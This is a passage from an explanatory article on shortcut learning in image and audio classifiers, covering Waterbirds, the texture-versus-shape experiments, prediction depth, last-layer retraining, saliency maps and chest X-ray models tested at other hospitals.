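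A rule that used only the background would average 95% accuracy and get every bird in the two mismatched groups wrong. The network that stopped training early behaved almost like this rule. The fully trained network classified 60% of new birds in its worst group correctly, so it had learned something about the birds themselves. But it had classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. This gap fits the theory that large networks memorise the exceptions to a cue. Average accuracy was a poor guide to these errors, since it differed by only 3.5 percentage points between the two networks, while worst-group accuracy differed by 53.

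Worst-group accuracy is less stable than average accuracy. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that ordinary training gives 98.1% on average and 70.7% for the worst group. Factors other than the background can also lower worst-group accuracy. Landbirds make up 77% of the training images, and *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* describes this majority as a second shortcut, because a network biased towards the more common label will misclassify waterbirds on any background. Changing the mix of species in the small groups also lowered worst-group accuracy for most of the repair methods compared in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025).

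### Texture against shape

In Waterbirds, the cue is the background, which is separate from the bird. Texture is harder to classify as a superficial cue because it is part of the object, like an elephant's skin. But people recognise objects mainly by shape, and many researchers assumed that image networks did the same.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption on convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and edge drawings. They had not been trained on such images, which alone could explain the failure, so the researchers then made more natural-looking images in which shape and texture conflicted.

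Researchers used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. They combined 160 pictures of objects with 48 of textures to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with elephant skin. Four networks had classified all the original pictures correctly. People saw each combined image for 0.3 seconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons for categories such as cat, elephant and bottle.

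Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks. Many of the images were hard to recognise, and these percentages exclude answers that matched neither.

Geirhos and colleagues also found that a network of the same design could learn to rely on shape, which ordinary photographs had not required. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a guide to the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the repainted images. This network chose shape over texture 81% of the time. It also did fairly well on ordinary photographs. The correct label was among its five likeliest for 82.6% of them (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 92.9% after normal training.

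### The 2025 challenge

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the experiment with combined images. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with the texture. It also spreads them over the whole picture, including the background, so the texture covers more area than the shape. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. Hermann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues that supports the objection about area. Networks classified by shape more often as the experimenters faded the background texture.

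Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in 800 photographs from the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the squares. A 6 × 6 grid also broke up the shapes of an object's parts (local shape). They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

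| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the basic ResNet-50 relied mainly on local shape rather than texture. Better training more than doubled the accuracy it kept when they disrupted local shape. CLIP came very close to people on every measure. Networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture.

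The two experiments can lead to different conclusions about the same network because they measure different things. Suppose a network gives an object 3 points for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape, names the object with the most points, and needs only 1 point to do so. If an image has a cat's shape and an elephant's texture, the network will always answer "elephant". If the texture is removed, the cat's shape still earns 2 points, so the network answers "cat". A conflict test would show a complete preference for texture, while a suppression test would show no dependence on it.

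The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture packed with bottles as a texture, although every bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues would treat those outlines as local shape.

Suppression has its own weaknesses. Burgert and colleagues found that a nearly identical setting of the smoothing filter left about half of the texture in place, and shuffling creates sharp edges between the squares that could confuse a network. A drop in accuracy may also reflect a lack of alternative features rather than a stronger reliance on the suppressed one. ResNet-50 lost 17% of its accuracy when the overall shape was removed, while people lost about 4%. People probably lost less because they could fall back on other features, not because they rely less on overall shape than the network does.

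Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems with the style-transfer images. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.73 for shape but 0.29 for texture, so people often could not tell what the texture was meant to be. Kim and colleagues then made new images that each contained one clear shape or one clear texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet chose the right label from all 1,000 for 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures.

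These networks can therefore recognise both texture and shape, so "biased towards texture" is too broad a description. The original experiment supports the narrower claim that when fine detail covers the whole picture and conflicts with an object's outline, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 usually classifies the image by the detail, while people classify it by the outline.

### Classifying from small patches

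Another way to remove a cue is to build a network that cannot use it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built one that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. They changed ResNet-50 so that each of its final features depended on only a small square patch of the image. The resulting network, a BagNet, scores every patch separately for each class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches are. Five loose wheels would therefore give it more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a whole bicycle.

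| Patch width, in pixels | Share of the image's area | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.2% | 70.0% |
| 17 | 0.6% | 80.5% |
| 33 | 2.2% | 87.6% |
| Whole image (ordinary ResNet-50) | 100% | 92.9% |

The figures for 9-pixel patches and for the whole image come from Geirhos and colleagues. With 17-pixel patches, a BagNet did as well as AlexNet, a 2012 network that can use the entire image.

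Because the patch scores add up, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed fingers against a greenish background, since people tend to hold the fish up for the camera. Other patches showed more sensible features, such as flamingo beaks and typewriter keys.

The later layers of a deep network are usually said to assemble parts into whole objects. BagNets have many layers, but they can combine parts only within a single patch of the image. They still scored within about five points of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A network therefore needed very little of the assembly that people associate with understanding an object to do well on ImageNet, and a high score was weak evidence that it did any.

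Ordinary networks seem to differ in how much they use the arrangement of an image's parts. VGG-16, an older network, came close to ignoring it. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled images into textures, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, and it hardly combined information from parts of an image more than 30 pixels apart. Deeper networks combined distant parts more. Burgert and colleagues' shuffling test also suggests that ResNet-50 uses arrangement. A 6 × 6 grid leaves squares about 37 pixels wide, larger than any BagNet patch, yet the basic ResNet-50 lost most of its accuracy when the squares were shuffled. Some of that loss may come from the artificial edges that shuffling creates.

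### Patterns that people cannot see

Patches of fur and keys are at least visible. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, showed that networks also learn from patterns that people cannot see. They started from adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that nevertheless make a network give the wrong answer. Many researchers regarded these errors as mere glitches. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the tiny changes contain real information about the classes:

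1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and chose another class at random, such as "cat".
2. They changed the pixels very slightly, until a trained network classified the image as a cat.
3. They labelled the image "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
4. After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

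The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, and nothing visible in it would help anyone learn what a cat is. In another version, the researchers chose the new labels by a fixed rule, such as labelling every dog "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images |
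|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The fixed rule makes the test especially strict because a visible dog always goes with the label "cat" in that training set. A network that learned only from visible features would therefore call every dog in the test a cat and get every image wrong. The new network scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned the invisible patterns, even though the visible features predicted the training labels perfectly. Even if a little visible information about the new class had leaked into the altered images, it would not explain this score, because the visible features here point to the wrong answer.

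So a feature can look meaningless to people and still be predictive. A network that uses such features is not making a statistical mistake, because they help it classify new photographs. They are superficial only in that the designers did not have them in mind.

The test photographs came from the same sources as the training data, so the experiment does not establish whether the patterns belong to cats and dogs or result from how the images were collected and processed. Patterns of the second kind could fail on images from other sources. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses whether such patterns are real aspects of the world that human senses are too coarse to detect. Not all adversarial examples depend on predictive patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes those that do from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots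 of one particular trained network.

### Planted cues in audio

Networks that classify sounds also take shortcuts. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) planted five cues by selecting recordings instead of editing them. To link applause with laughter, for example, they chose applause clips that all contained laughter and clips of other sounds that contained none. They trained one model on this selection and another on clips without any laughter. Each model was a small classifier on top of a pretrained audio network.

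The table shows how the models trained with the cue performed with and without it. The score is the average of a model's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Target sound | Planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Did the model adopt the cue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Yes |
| Bird | Wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Yes |
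| Car | Male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Yes |
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Yes |
| Dog | Clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | No |

The model for liquids did little better than chance once the voices were gone, whereas a model trained without the voices scored 0.83 on the same clips. The dog model did not rely on the clock, although every dog clip in its training data contained one. A cue can therefore be perfectly predictive without becoming a shortcut. This may be because barking is easier to detect than ticking, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

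Clips selected for having or lacking a cue can also differ in other ways. The bird model trained without wind scored 0.85 on windy clips and 0.76 on the others, so the windy clips were probably easier for other reasons. That would account for roughly half of the drop from 0.89 to 0.71. No such difference appeared for liquids, where the evidence of a shortcut is strongest.

Bolaños and colleagues also wanted to find shortcuts without knowing in advance what to look for. Their method silences short stretches of a clip to find which ones affect the model's answer. Six audio-language models then describe the stretches that matter most, and a language model picks out the recurring concepts. The method keeps a concept if at least three of the six models support it. It identified laughter, male speech and, for liquids, "speaking". It detected the wind only as a "continuous sound", so a person would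 have to listen to the clips to identify it. For the dog model, it correctly reported no clock.

### From planted cues to natural data

Planted cues show that a network can adopt a shortcut, but not how common or strong such cues are in natural data. Researchers chose the 95% match between bird type and background in the Waterbirds training images, just as they chose to include laughter in every applause clip. With a weaker cue or more exceptions, the same network might have relied more on the birds.

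A repair method's results on one dataset do not reliably carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared repair methods on several datasets. Their scores on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, agreed only mildly. Methods that did better on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++, another image dataset.

Bolaños and colleagues found a cue they had not planted. Their method listed "crowd noise" for the applause model trained without laughter, and 21 of the 30 applause clips they had used to explain the model had crowd-related tags. To measure how much the model depended on the crowd, they would have needed a matching set of applause clips without a crowd.

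## Examining the layers for the cue and the concept

A network that classifies a duck on land as a landbird may never have learned what a duck looks like, or it may have learned this but given the background more weight. Both networks would get the same test score, but only the first would have to learn something new to correct the error, because the second already computes the information it needs.

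One way to tell the cue and the concept apart is to remove the cue. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on several versions of the Waterbirds data, then tested them on images of birds against a plain grey background. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images | Tested on land and water backgrounds | Tested on grey |
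|---|---|---|
| 50% of birds on the matching background | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% on the matching background | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% on the matching background | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| All birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any exceptions to the cue did very badly when the background was misleading. When the background was removed, it recognised birds almost as well as a network trained without the cue. But all four networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so some of this ability may have come from that earlier training.

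### Linear probes

Removing a cue from the image can also mislead. If the cue is a handwritten 0 or 1, for example, a blank space may look more like a 1 to the network, because a 1 has fewer white pixels. A linear probe leaves the image alone and examines the representation instead:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights cannot change.
2. Run labelled images through it and record the representation at one layer. Just before the output of a ResNet-50, this is a list of 2,048 numbers for each image.
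3. Fit a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts a chosen property from these numbers.
4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new images.

The classifier can do little more than compute a weighted sum of the numbers, so if it is accurate, the layer must already encode the property in a form that is easy to read off. If most of the ducks in the images for step 3 were on water, a probe for "duck" could succeed by detecting the water. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore fitted their probes to equal numbers of images from each group.

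They applied this test to images like those Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, with a simple digit above a harder picture. These networks started from random weights. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the networks relied on the digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Yet a probe of the final convolutional layer could still distinguish 7s from 9s, or coats from dresses, with high accuracy. It was much less accurate on cars and trucks, the hardest pair. When the digit did not match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the probe did almost as well on all three pairs as a network trained without the digits.

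So a network can encode a concept without using it in its answers. But the result for cars and trucks suggests that the network may not learn the concept well if the cue is perfect and much simpler than the concept.

A probe cannot show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) point out in *ICON Decomposition* that such methods also flag concepts that are merely correlated with the outcome. For example, a probe might detect a patient's age in a skin cancer classifier only because the signs of cancer are more common in older patients.

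### Prediction depth

Probes at every layer can show how early a network reaches its answer. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) uses a probe that finds the 30 training images whose representations are most similar to a given image's and takes their most common label. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which this probe and all later ones agree with the network's final answer. If the probes at five successive layers give "dog", "cat", "dog", "cat" and "cat", and the network answers "cat", the prediction depth is four.

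Baldock and colleagues trained three types of network on four image datasets. Clear examples of a class tended to have a low prediction depth, while confusing or mislabelled ones had a high depth. Predictions that formed in early layers were also more likely to be correct. But the training and test images came from the same datasets, so an easy cue would have helped on the test images too.

*Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) treats a low prediction depth as a possible warning sign. If a task is difficult even for experts, a network that reaches its answer in the first few layers is probably relying on an easier cue. The first test used a planted cue, a white patch whose position indicated which of ten Japanese characters an image showed. The mean prediction depth was 1.1 with the patch and 5.3 without it. The network trained with the patch correctly classified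 only about 8% of characters without it, slightly worse than guessing, while the network trained without the patch scored about 98%.

Murali and colleagues then examined a real cue in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The task was to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The drain shows up on the X-ray and is a sign that doctors have already diagnosed the patient. They compared two groups of patients, those with a drain and those without, against the same healthy people. They used DenseNet-121, a network with 121 layers.

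| | Every ill patient has a drain | No ill patient has a drain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction depth | 53 | 75 |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.74 |

The network needed fewer layers and was much better at detecting the illness when the drain was present. This is fairly direct evidence that a deep network can rely on shallow processing. Once early layers have picked up an easy cue, later layers may leave the answer unchanged. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the drain, since patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as how far the lung had collapsed.

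Many images had a prediction depth near layer 4 or layer 40. These two peaks appeared after one pass through the training data and hardly changed afterwards. Accuracy and AUC showed no such warning sign during training. In two other sets of chest X-rays, where the ill and healthy patients came from different sources, many predictions formed within the first four layers.

A low prediction depth does not prove that a network has taken a shortcut, because a network that sorts traffic lights by colour should also reach its answers early. It also does not mean that the cue affects only the early layers, since shortcut learning can be spread through the whole network.

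Prediction depth can also help predict which cues will do harm. Murali and colleagues trained a network to tell coats from dresses in images where a second picture, placed above the clothes, always matched the label. When the second picture was a digit, which had a lower prediction depth than the clothes, accuracy fell to 51% once they blanked it out. When it was an aeroplane or a car, which had a higher depth than the clothes, accuracy stayed at 99% after they blanked it out. The network relied on the cue only when it was easier than the concept.

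### Retraining the last layer

If the representation already encodes the concept, replacing the last layer should be enough to make the network use it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with a method they call deep feature reweighting. They trained a network in the usual way, discarded its last layer and froze the rest. They fitted a new last layer to a small set of images in which the cue did not predict the label. The new layer is a linear probe for the label, and its output is also the network's prediction.

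The small set must contain equal numbers of images from each group, so someone must label each image's class and cue. Kirichenko and colleagues took these images from the validation data, which developers set aside to choose settings. They kept all the images in the smallest group and drew the same number at random from each of the others. They repeated the sampling and training ten times and averaged the resulting weights.

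The main alternative is to reweight the groups while training the whole network. The best-known method, group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), gives each group a weight in the loss and increases that weight when the network does badly on the group. It requires a group label for every training image. The table compares the two methods on four tasks, with average accuracy in brackets.

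| Task | Cue | Ordinary training | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% (98.1%) | 92.9% (94.2%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| Hair colour in CelebA | Gender | 46.9% (95.3%) | 88.3% (91.3%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| Whether two sentences agree or conflict | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% (82.8%) | 74.7% (82.1%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |
| Toxic comments | Mention of a social group | 55.6% (92.1%) | 70.1% (87.2%) | 69.9% (88.9%) |

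Retraining only the last layer did about as well as reweighting the groups throughout training. Since the earlier layers had not changed, they must already have encoded enough about the birds, hair or text to support the better answers. For these tasks, much of the problem was how the last layer weighted the features.

The earlier layers matter more in other cases. Kirichenko and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and retrained its last layer on Geirhos and colleagues' repainted photographs. When shape and texture conflicted, the share of answers that followed shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on repainted photographs had raised that share to 81%. Retraining the last layer also can't recover a feature that the network never learned, which LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory predicts will happen when exceptions to the cue are extremely rare.

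Some methods avoid labelling the cue in the training data. *Just Train Twice*, for example, trains one network, treats the examples it misclassifies as likely exceptions to a cue, and gives them extra weight when training a second network. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds. But its developers still used group labels on the validation data to choose its settings, as the developers of nearly all such methods do.

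### How saliency maps work

A network may still use the cue even if its worst-group accuracy has improved. To find out what affects its answers, researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the most influential parts of an image.

Layer-wise relevance propagation makes a heatmap by tracing a network's output back to the pixels. If an output of 6 is the sum of 4 from one neuron and 2 from another, those neurons receive relevance scores of 4 and 2. The method then divides each score among the neurons in the previous layer, in proportion to what they contributed, and repeats this until it reaches the image. The pixels' scores add up to the original output. Another common method, Grad-CAM, starts from the grids of activity in a convolutional layer. It weights each grid by how strongly a small change in it would affect the output, adds the weighted grids together and stretches the result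 over the image.

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) show a case where the maps work well. They trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs with a corner watermark that was usually bolder when the person was smiling. The maps clearly highlighted the watermark, and for some smiling faces they showed that the network had ignored the mouth.

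The watermark was easy to find because it was separate from the face. A map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not which property of that part. The map will highlight tissue whether the network classifies it by the colour of the stain or the shape of the cells. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that someone who knows the subject still has to decide which features are relevant.

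Comparing a model with one trained without the cue also helps. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (2023) found that planting a cue usually changed a network's saliency maps dramatically. Two networks trained in the same way on clean data also produced somewhat different maps, but the cue made a larger difference. However, a developer who does not suspect a cue will not have a clean model for comparison.

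Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this harder situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks that verifiably relied on planted cues, then tested whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the cue to someone unaware of it: saliency maps, tests for chosen concepts, and methods that find the training images that most influenced an answer. None was effective at revealing an unknown cue, especially one that is hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. A normal-looking saliency map is therefore weak evidence that a network has no shortcut. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

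Delzer and Bender tried to find cues by grouping similar saliency maps, using spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). If some maps highlight the mouth and others the watermark, they should form two clusters. The method worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. It worked badly for the watermark. It identified 30 unsmiling faces as having a bold watermark, but only 6 of them did. For hair colour, the clusters often followed the background's colour instead of the person's gender, which was the cue the researchers were looking for. The researchers usually had to pick out the clusters by eye, and they doubted that someone who did not already know the cue could have done the same.

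### Neurons that respond to the cue

Researchers can also make a saliency map for a single neuron. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) used such maps to calculate a "neuron spurious score". They marked the region of each image that contains the cue, kept only the strongest part of the neuron's map, and measured the share of that part that fell inside the region. The score is the average share over 50 images. A score of 0 means the strongest part of the map never overlaps the cue region, and 1 means it always lies entirely within it.

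They applied this to photographs of skin lesions in which coloured patches appeared beside nearly half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. For the tests, they pasted patches next to malignant lesions. A ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 37% of those with one.

Neurons in the layer just before the output had scores from 0 to about 0.8. Some consistently responded to the patch and others to the lesion, but many switched between the two from one image to the next. Disconnecting the neurons with scores above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%, so the cue's influence was not confined to a few neurons.

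Le and colleagues also measured the score before and after last-layer retraining.

| Network and data | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Average score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 37% | 71% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | 16% | 76% | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% | 0.14 | 0.14 |

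Retraining greatly improved accuracy, although the new last layer still used neurons that responded to the cue. Such neurons can help the layer detect the lesion. If one neuron responds to both the lesion and the patch, and another only to the patch, subtracting the second from the first leaves a signal for the lesion. Le and colleagues likewise suggest that retraining works by changing how the neurons combine, and they conclude that it does not remove what the network has learned about the cue.

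By contrast, removing connections throughout the network with a pruning method called PruSC raised worst-group accuracy on the skin lesions to 73% and lowered the average score to 0.18. But the cue and the concept were partly mixed together. When the researchers removed the connections that mattered for benign lesions with patches, accuracy on malignant lesions without patches also fell, from 57% to 49%.

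ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides an image into small squares and combines information from all of them using a mechanism called attention. Its neurons had low scores because their maps were spread widely over the image, so the score is less informative for this type of network. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) found a similar difference. Keeping only the 50 neurons that responded least to the background improved worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, but the same selection method made DINOv2, a large vision transformer, perform worse. DINOv2's individual neurons probably respond to both background and object.

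Some networks form separate parts for the cue and the concept. *Complexity Matters* (2024) describes a four-layer network, trained on an artificial task, in which neurons for the intended feature and neurons for the cue each drew mainly on neurons of their own kind in the layer below. Researchers know less about how the parts of medical vision transformers work together. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that no known earlier work had identified the components that carry out a shortcut in such a network.

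### Repairs with very few exceptions

Kirichenko and colleagues had enough labelled images to retrain the last layer properly. Delzer and Bender compared repairs under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and the cue matched the label in 98% of cases in at least one class. Each rare group therefore had only eight training images and two validation images. They first trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, then applied five repairs to it:

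- last-layer retraining
- Group DRO
- projection (P-ClArC), which finds the direction in the representation that separates images with and without the cue, then removes differences along it
- a sensitivity penalty (RR-ClArC), which continues training with a penalty on the network's response to that direction
- counterfactual training (CFKD), which edits images until the network changes its answer. A teacher then checks each edited image. If its true class has not changed, it goes into the training data with its original label.

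The table gives worst-group accuracy for the versions in which both classes had a rare group, and for the follicle images, whose natural imbalance the researchers kept. The first four methods had the correct group labels.

| Task and cue | Before repair | Last layer | Group DRO | Projection | Penalty | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
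| Smiling; watermark | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair; gender | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue; hospital's colour cast | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

No method was best on every task. Counterfactual training gave the highest accuracy averaged over the four groups in six of nine comparisons, some of which used versions with only one rare group. But on the second version of the tissue data, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%, while Group DRO raised it to 76%.

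Last-layer retraining did much worse here than in Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, probably because of the images used for it. In most cases there were only 32, all from the original training set. The network had usually memorised them already, so the loss was close to zero and there was almost nothing to learn. For the follicles there were 93 images per group, not all of them memorised, and last-layer retraining achieved the best worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using images that the network has not seen.

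The design may also have put Group DRO at a disadvantage. Delzer and Bender applied it to a network that already relied on the cue, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Counterfactual training had an advantage because the teacher was a network trained on balanced data. In practice, a human expert would replace the teacher and have to judge four edited images for every original, or about 4,000 for most of these datasets. Bender is also one of the inventors of counterfactual training, so an independent test would be useful.

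Counterfactual training was the only one of the five methods that did not need labels for the cue. The teacher has to know the concept but does not need to suspect a particular shortcut beforehand. The other methods usually did worse when the labels came from SpRAy rather than the researchers. Even with correct labels, two validation images per rare group were too few to choose a method's settings reliably.

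### Fractured representations

These repairs improve a network's answers, but Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that correct answers can come from very different internal arrangements. They call one such arrangement a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetrical face separately, and entangled because the same parts of the network affect things that ought to be independent.

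Their evidence comes from small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes the coordinates of a point and outputs its colour. Each neuron also has a value at every point, so the researchers could display that neuron's values as a picture. They compared two kinds of network that drew the same image. The first kind had evolved on Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the program made variations on them. The researchers trained the second kind by gradient descent to copy the finished picture.

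The evolved and trained networks produced practically the same outputs, but their neurons behaved differently. In the evolved networks, many neurons corresponded to meaningful parts or symmetries of the picture. For example, changing one weight in a network that drew a skull could open and close the skull's mouth. In the trained networks, neurons showed disorderly patterns, and changing a weight tended to distort the picture in ways that made little sense.

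A linear probe could miss this difference, because it tests only whether information is easy to read from a layer, not how the network organises it. The neurons that switched between skin lesions and coloured patches show similar entanglement in an image classifier. But Kumar and colleagues' networks each drew one picture and had no cue to exploit, so the experiment does not show that disorder inside a network causes shortcuts. Many human choices also shaped the evolved networks, so it is hard to attribute the disorder to gradient descent alone. It remains a hypothesis that large models have the same problem and generalise less well because of it.

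## Chest X-ray models tested at other hospitals

Hospitals accidentally add cues to medical images. X-ray machines differ in contrast, technicians place their own markers in the picture, and some hospitals treat much sicker patients than others. A network can therefore learn to associate a certain look with illness. The standard check is to test the model at another hospital. Such tests have shown that several chest X-ray models relied on these cues, but a model can still pass if it relies on a cue that is the same at every hospital.

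### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) tested whether deep networks for X-rays work at hospitals other than those that supplied their training data. The researchers believed it was the first study to do so. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

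| Hospital system | X-rays | Patients | X-rays labelled as pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1,353 (1.2%) |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 12,904 | 14,515 (34.2%) |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 39 (1.0%) |

The pneumonia rates differ so much partly because the hospitals' patients were different. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which are used at the bedside when a patient is too ill to travel, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. The Mount Sinai labels also differed because they came from a program that read the radiologists' reports and counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. These differences in patients and labels made the hospital a confounder.

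The researchers trained DenseNet-121 on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. No patient appeared in both the training and test data. The table gives the AUCs.

| Trained on | Internal test | Test at the other large hospital | Test at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The study compared internal and external test scores in five cases. Scores were significantly lower on the external test in three of them. Each single-hospital model did worse at the other's hospital, and the pooled model did worse at Indiana. The single-hospital models also scored slightly lower at Indiana, but those differences could have been due to chance. With only 39 positive images from Indiana, the study could easily have missed a real drop. The 95% confidence interval for the Mount Sinai model there runs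 from 0.674 to 0.838.

Zech and colleagues found that the pooled model scored 0.931 on both hospitals' images combined, but only 0.733 on NIH images alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone. The separate scores were almost the same as those of the models trained on one hospital, so pooling had raised the combined score without making the model noticeably better at telling ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital.

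### Sorting patients by hospital

Zech and colleagues also tested a trivial model that ranks patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the X-ray. It ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, and it had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test images.

The counts in the first table explain this figure. Across the two hospitals, Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the 15,868 positive images and NIH supplied 79.9% of the 138,648 negative ones. The AUC is based on random pairs of one positive and one negative image, which fall into four kinds depending on which hospital each image came from.

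| Positive image from | Negative image from | Share of pairs | Order when sorted by hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.4% | Tie |
| NIH | NIH | 6.8% | Tie |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Wrong |

Ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.731 plus half of 0.252, or 0.857. This is also the mean of 91.5% and 79.9%. The published figure is slightly higher because it covers only the test images, where the shares differ a little.

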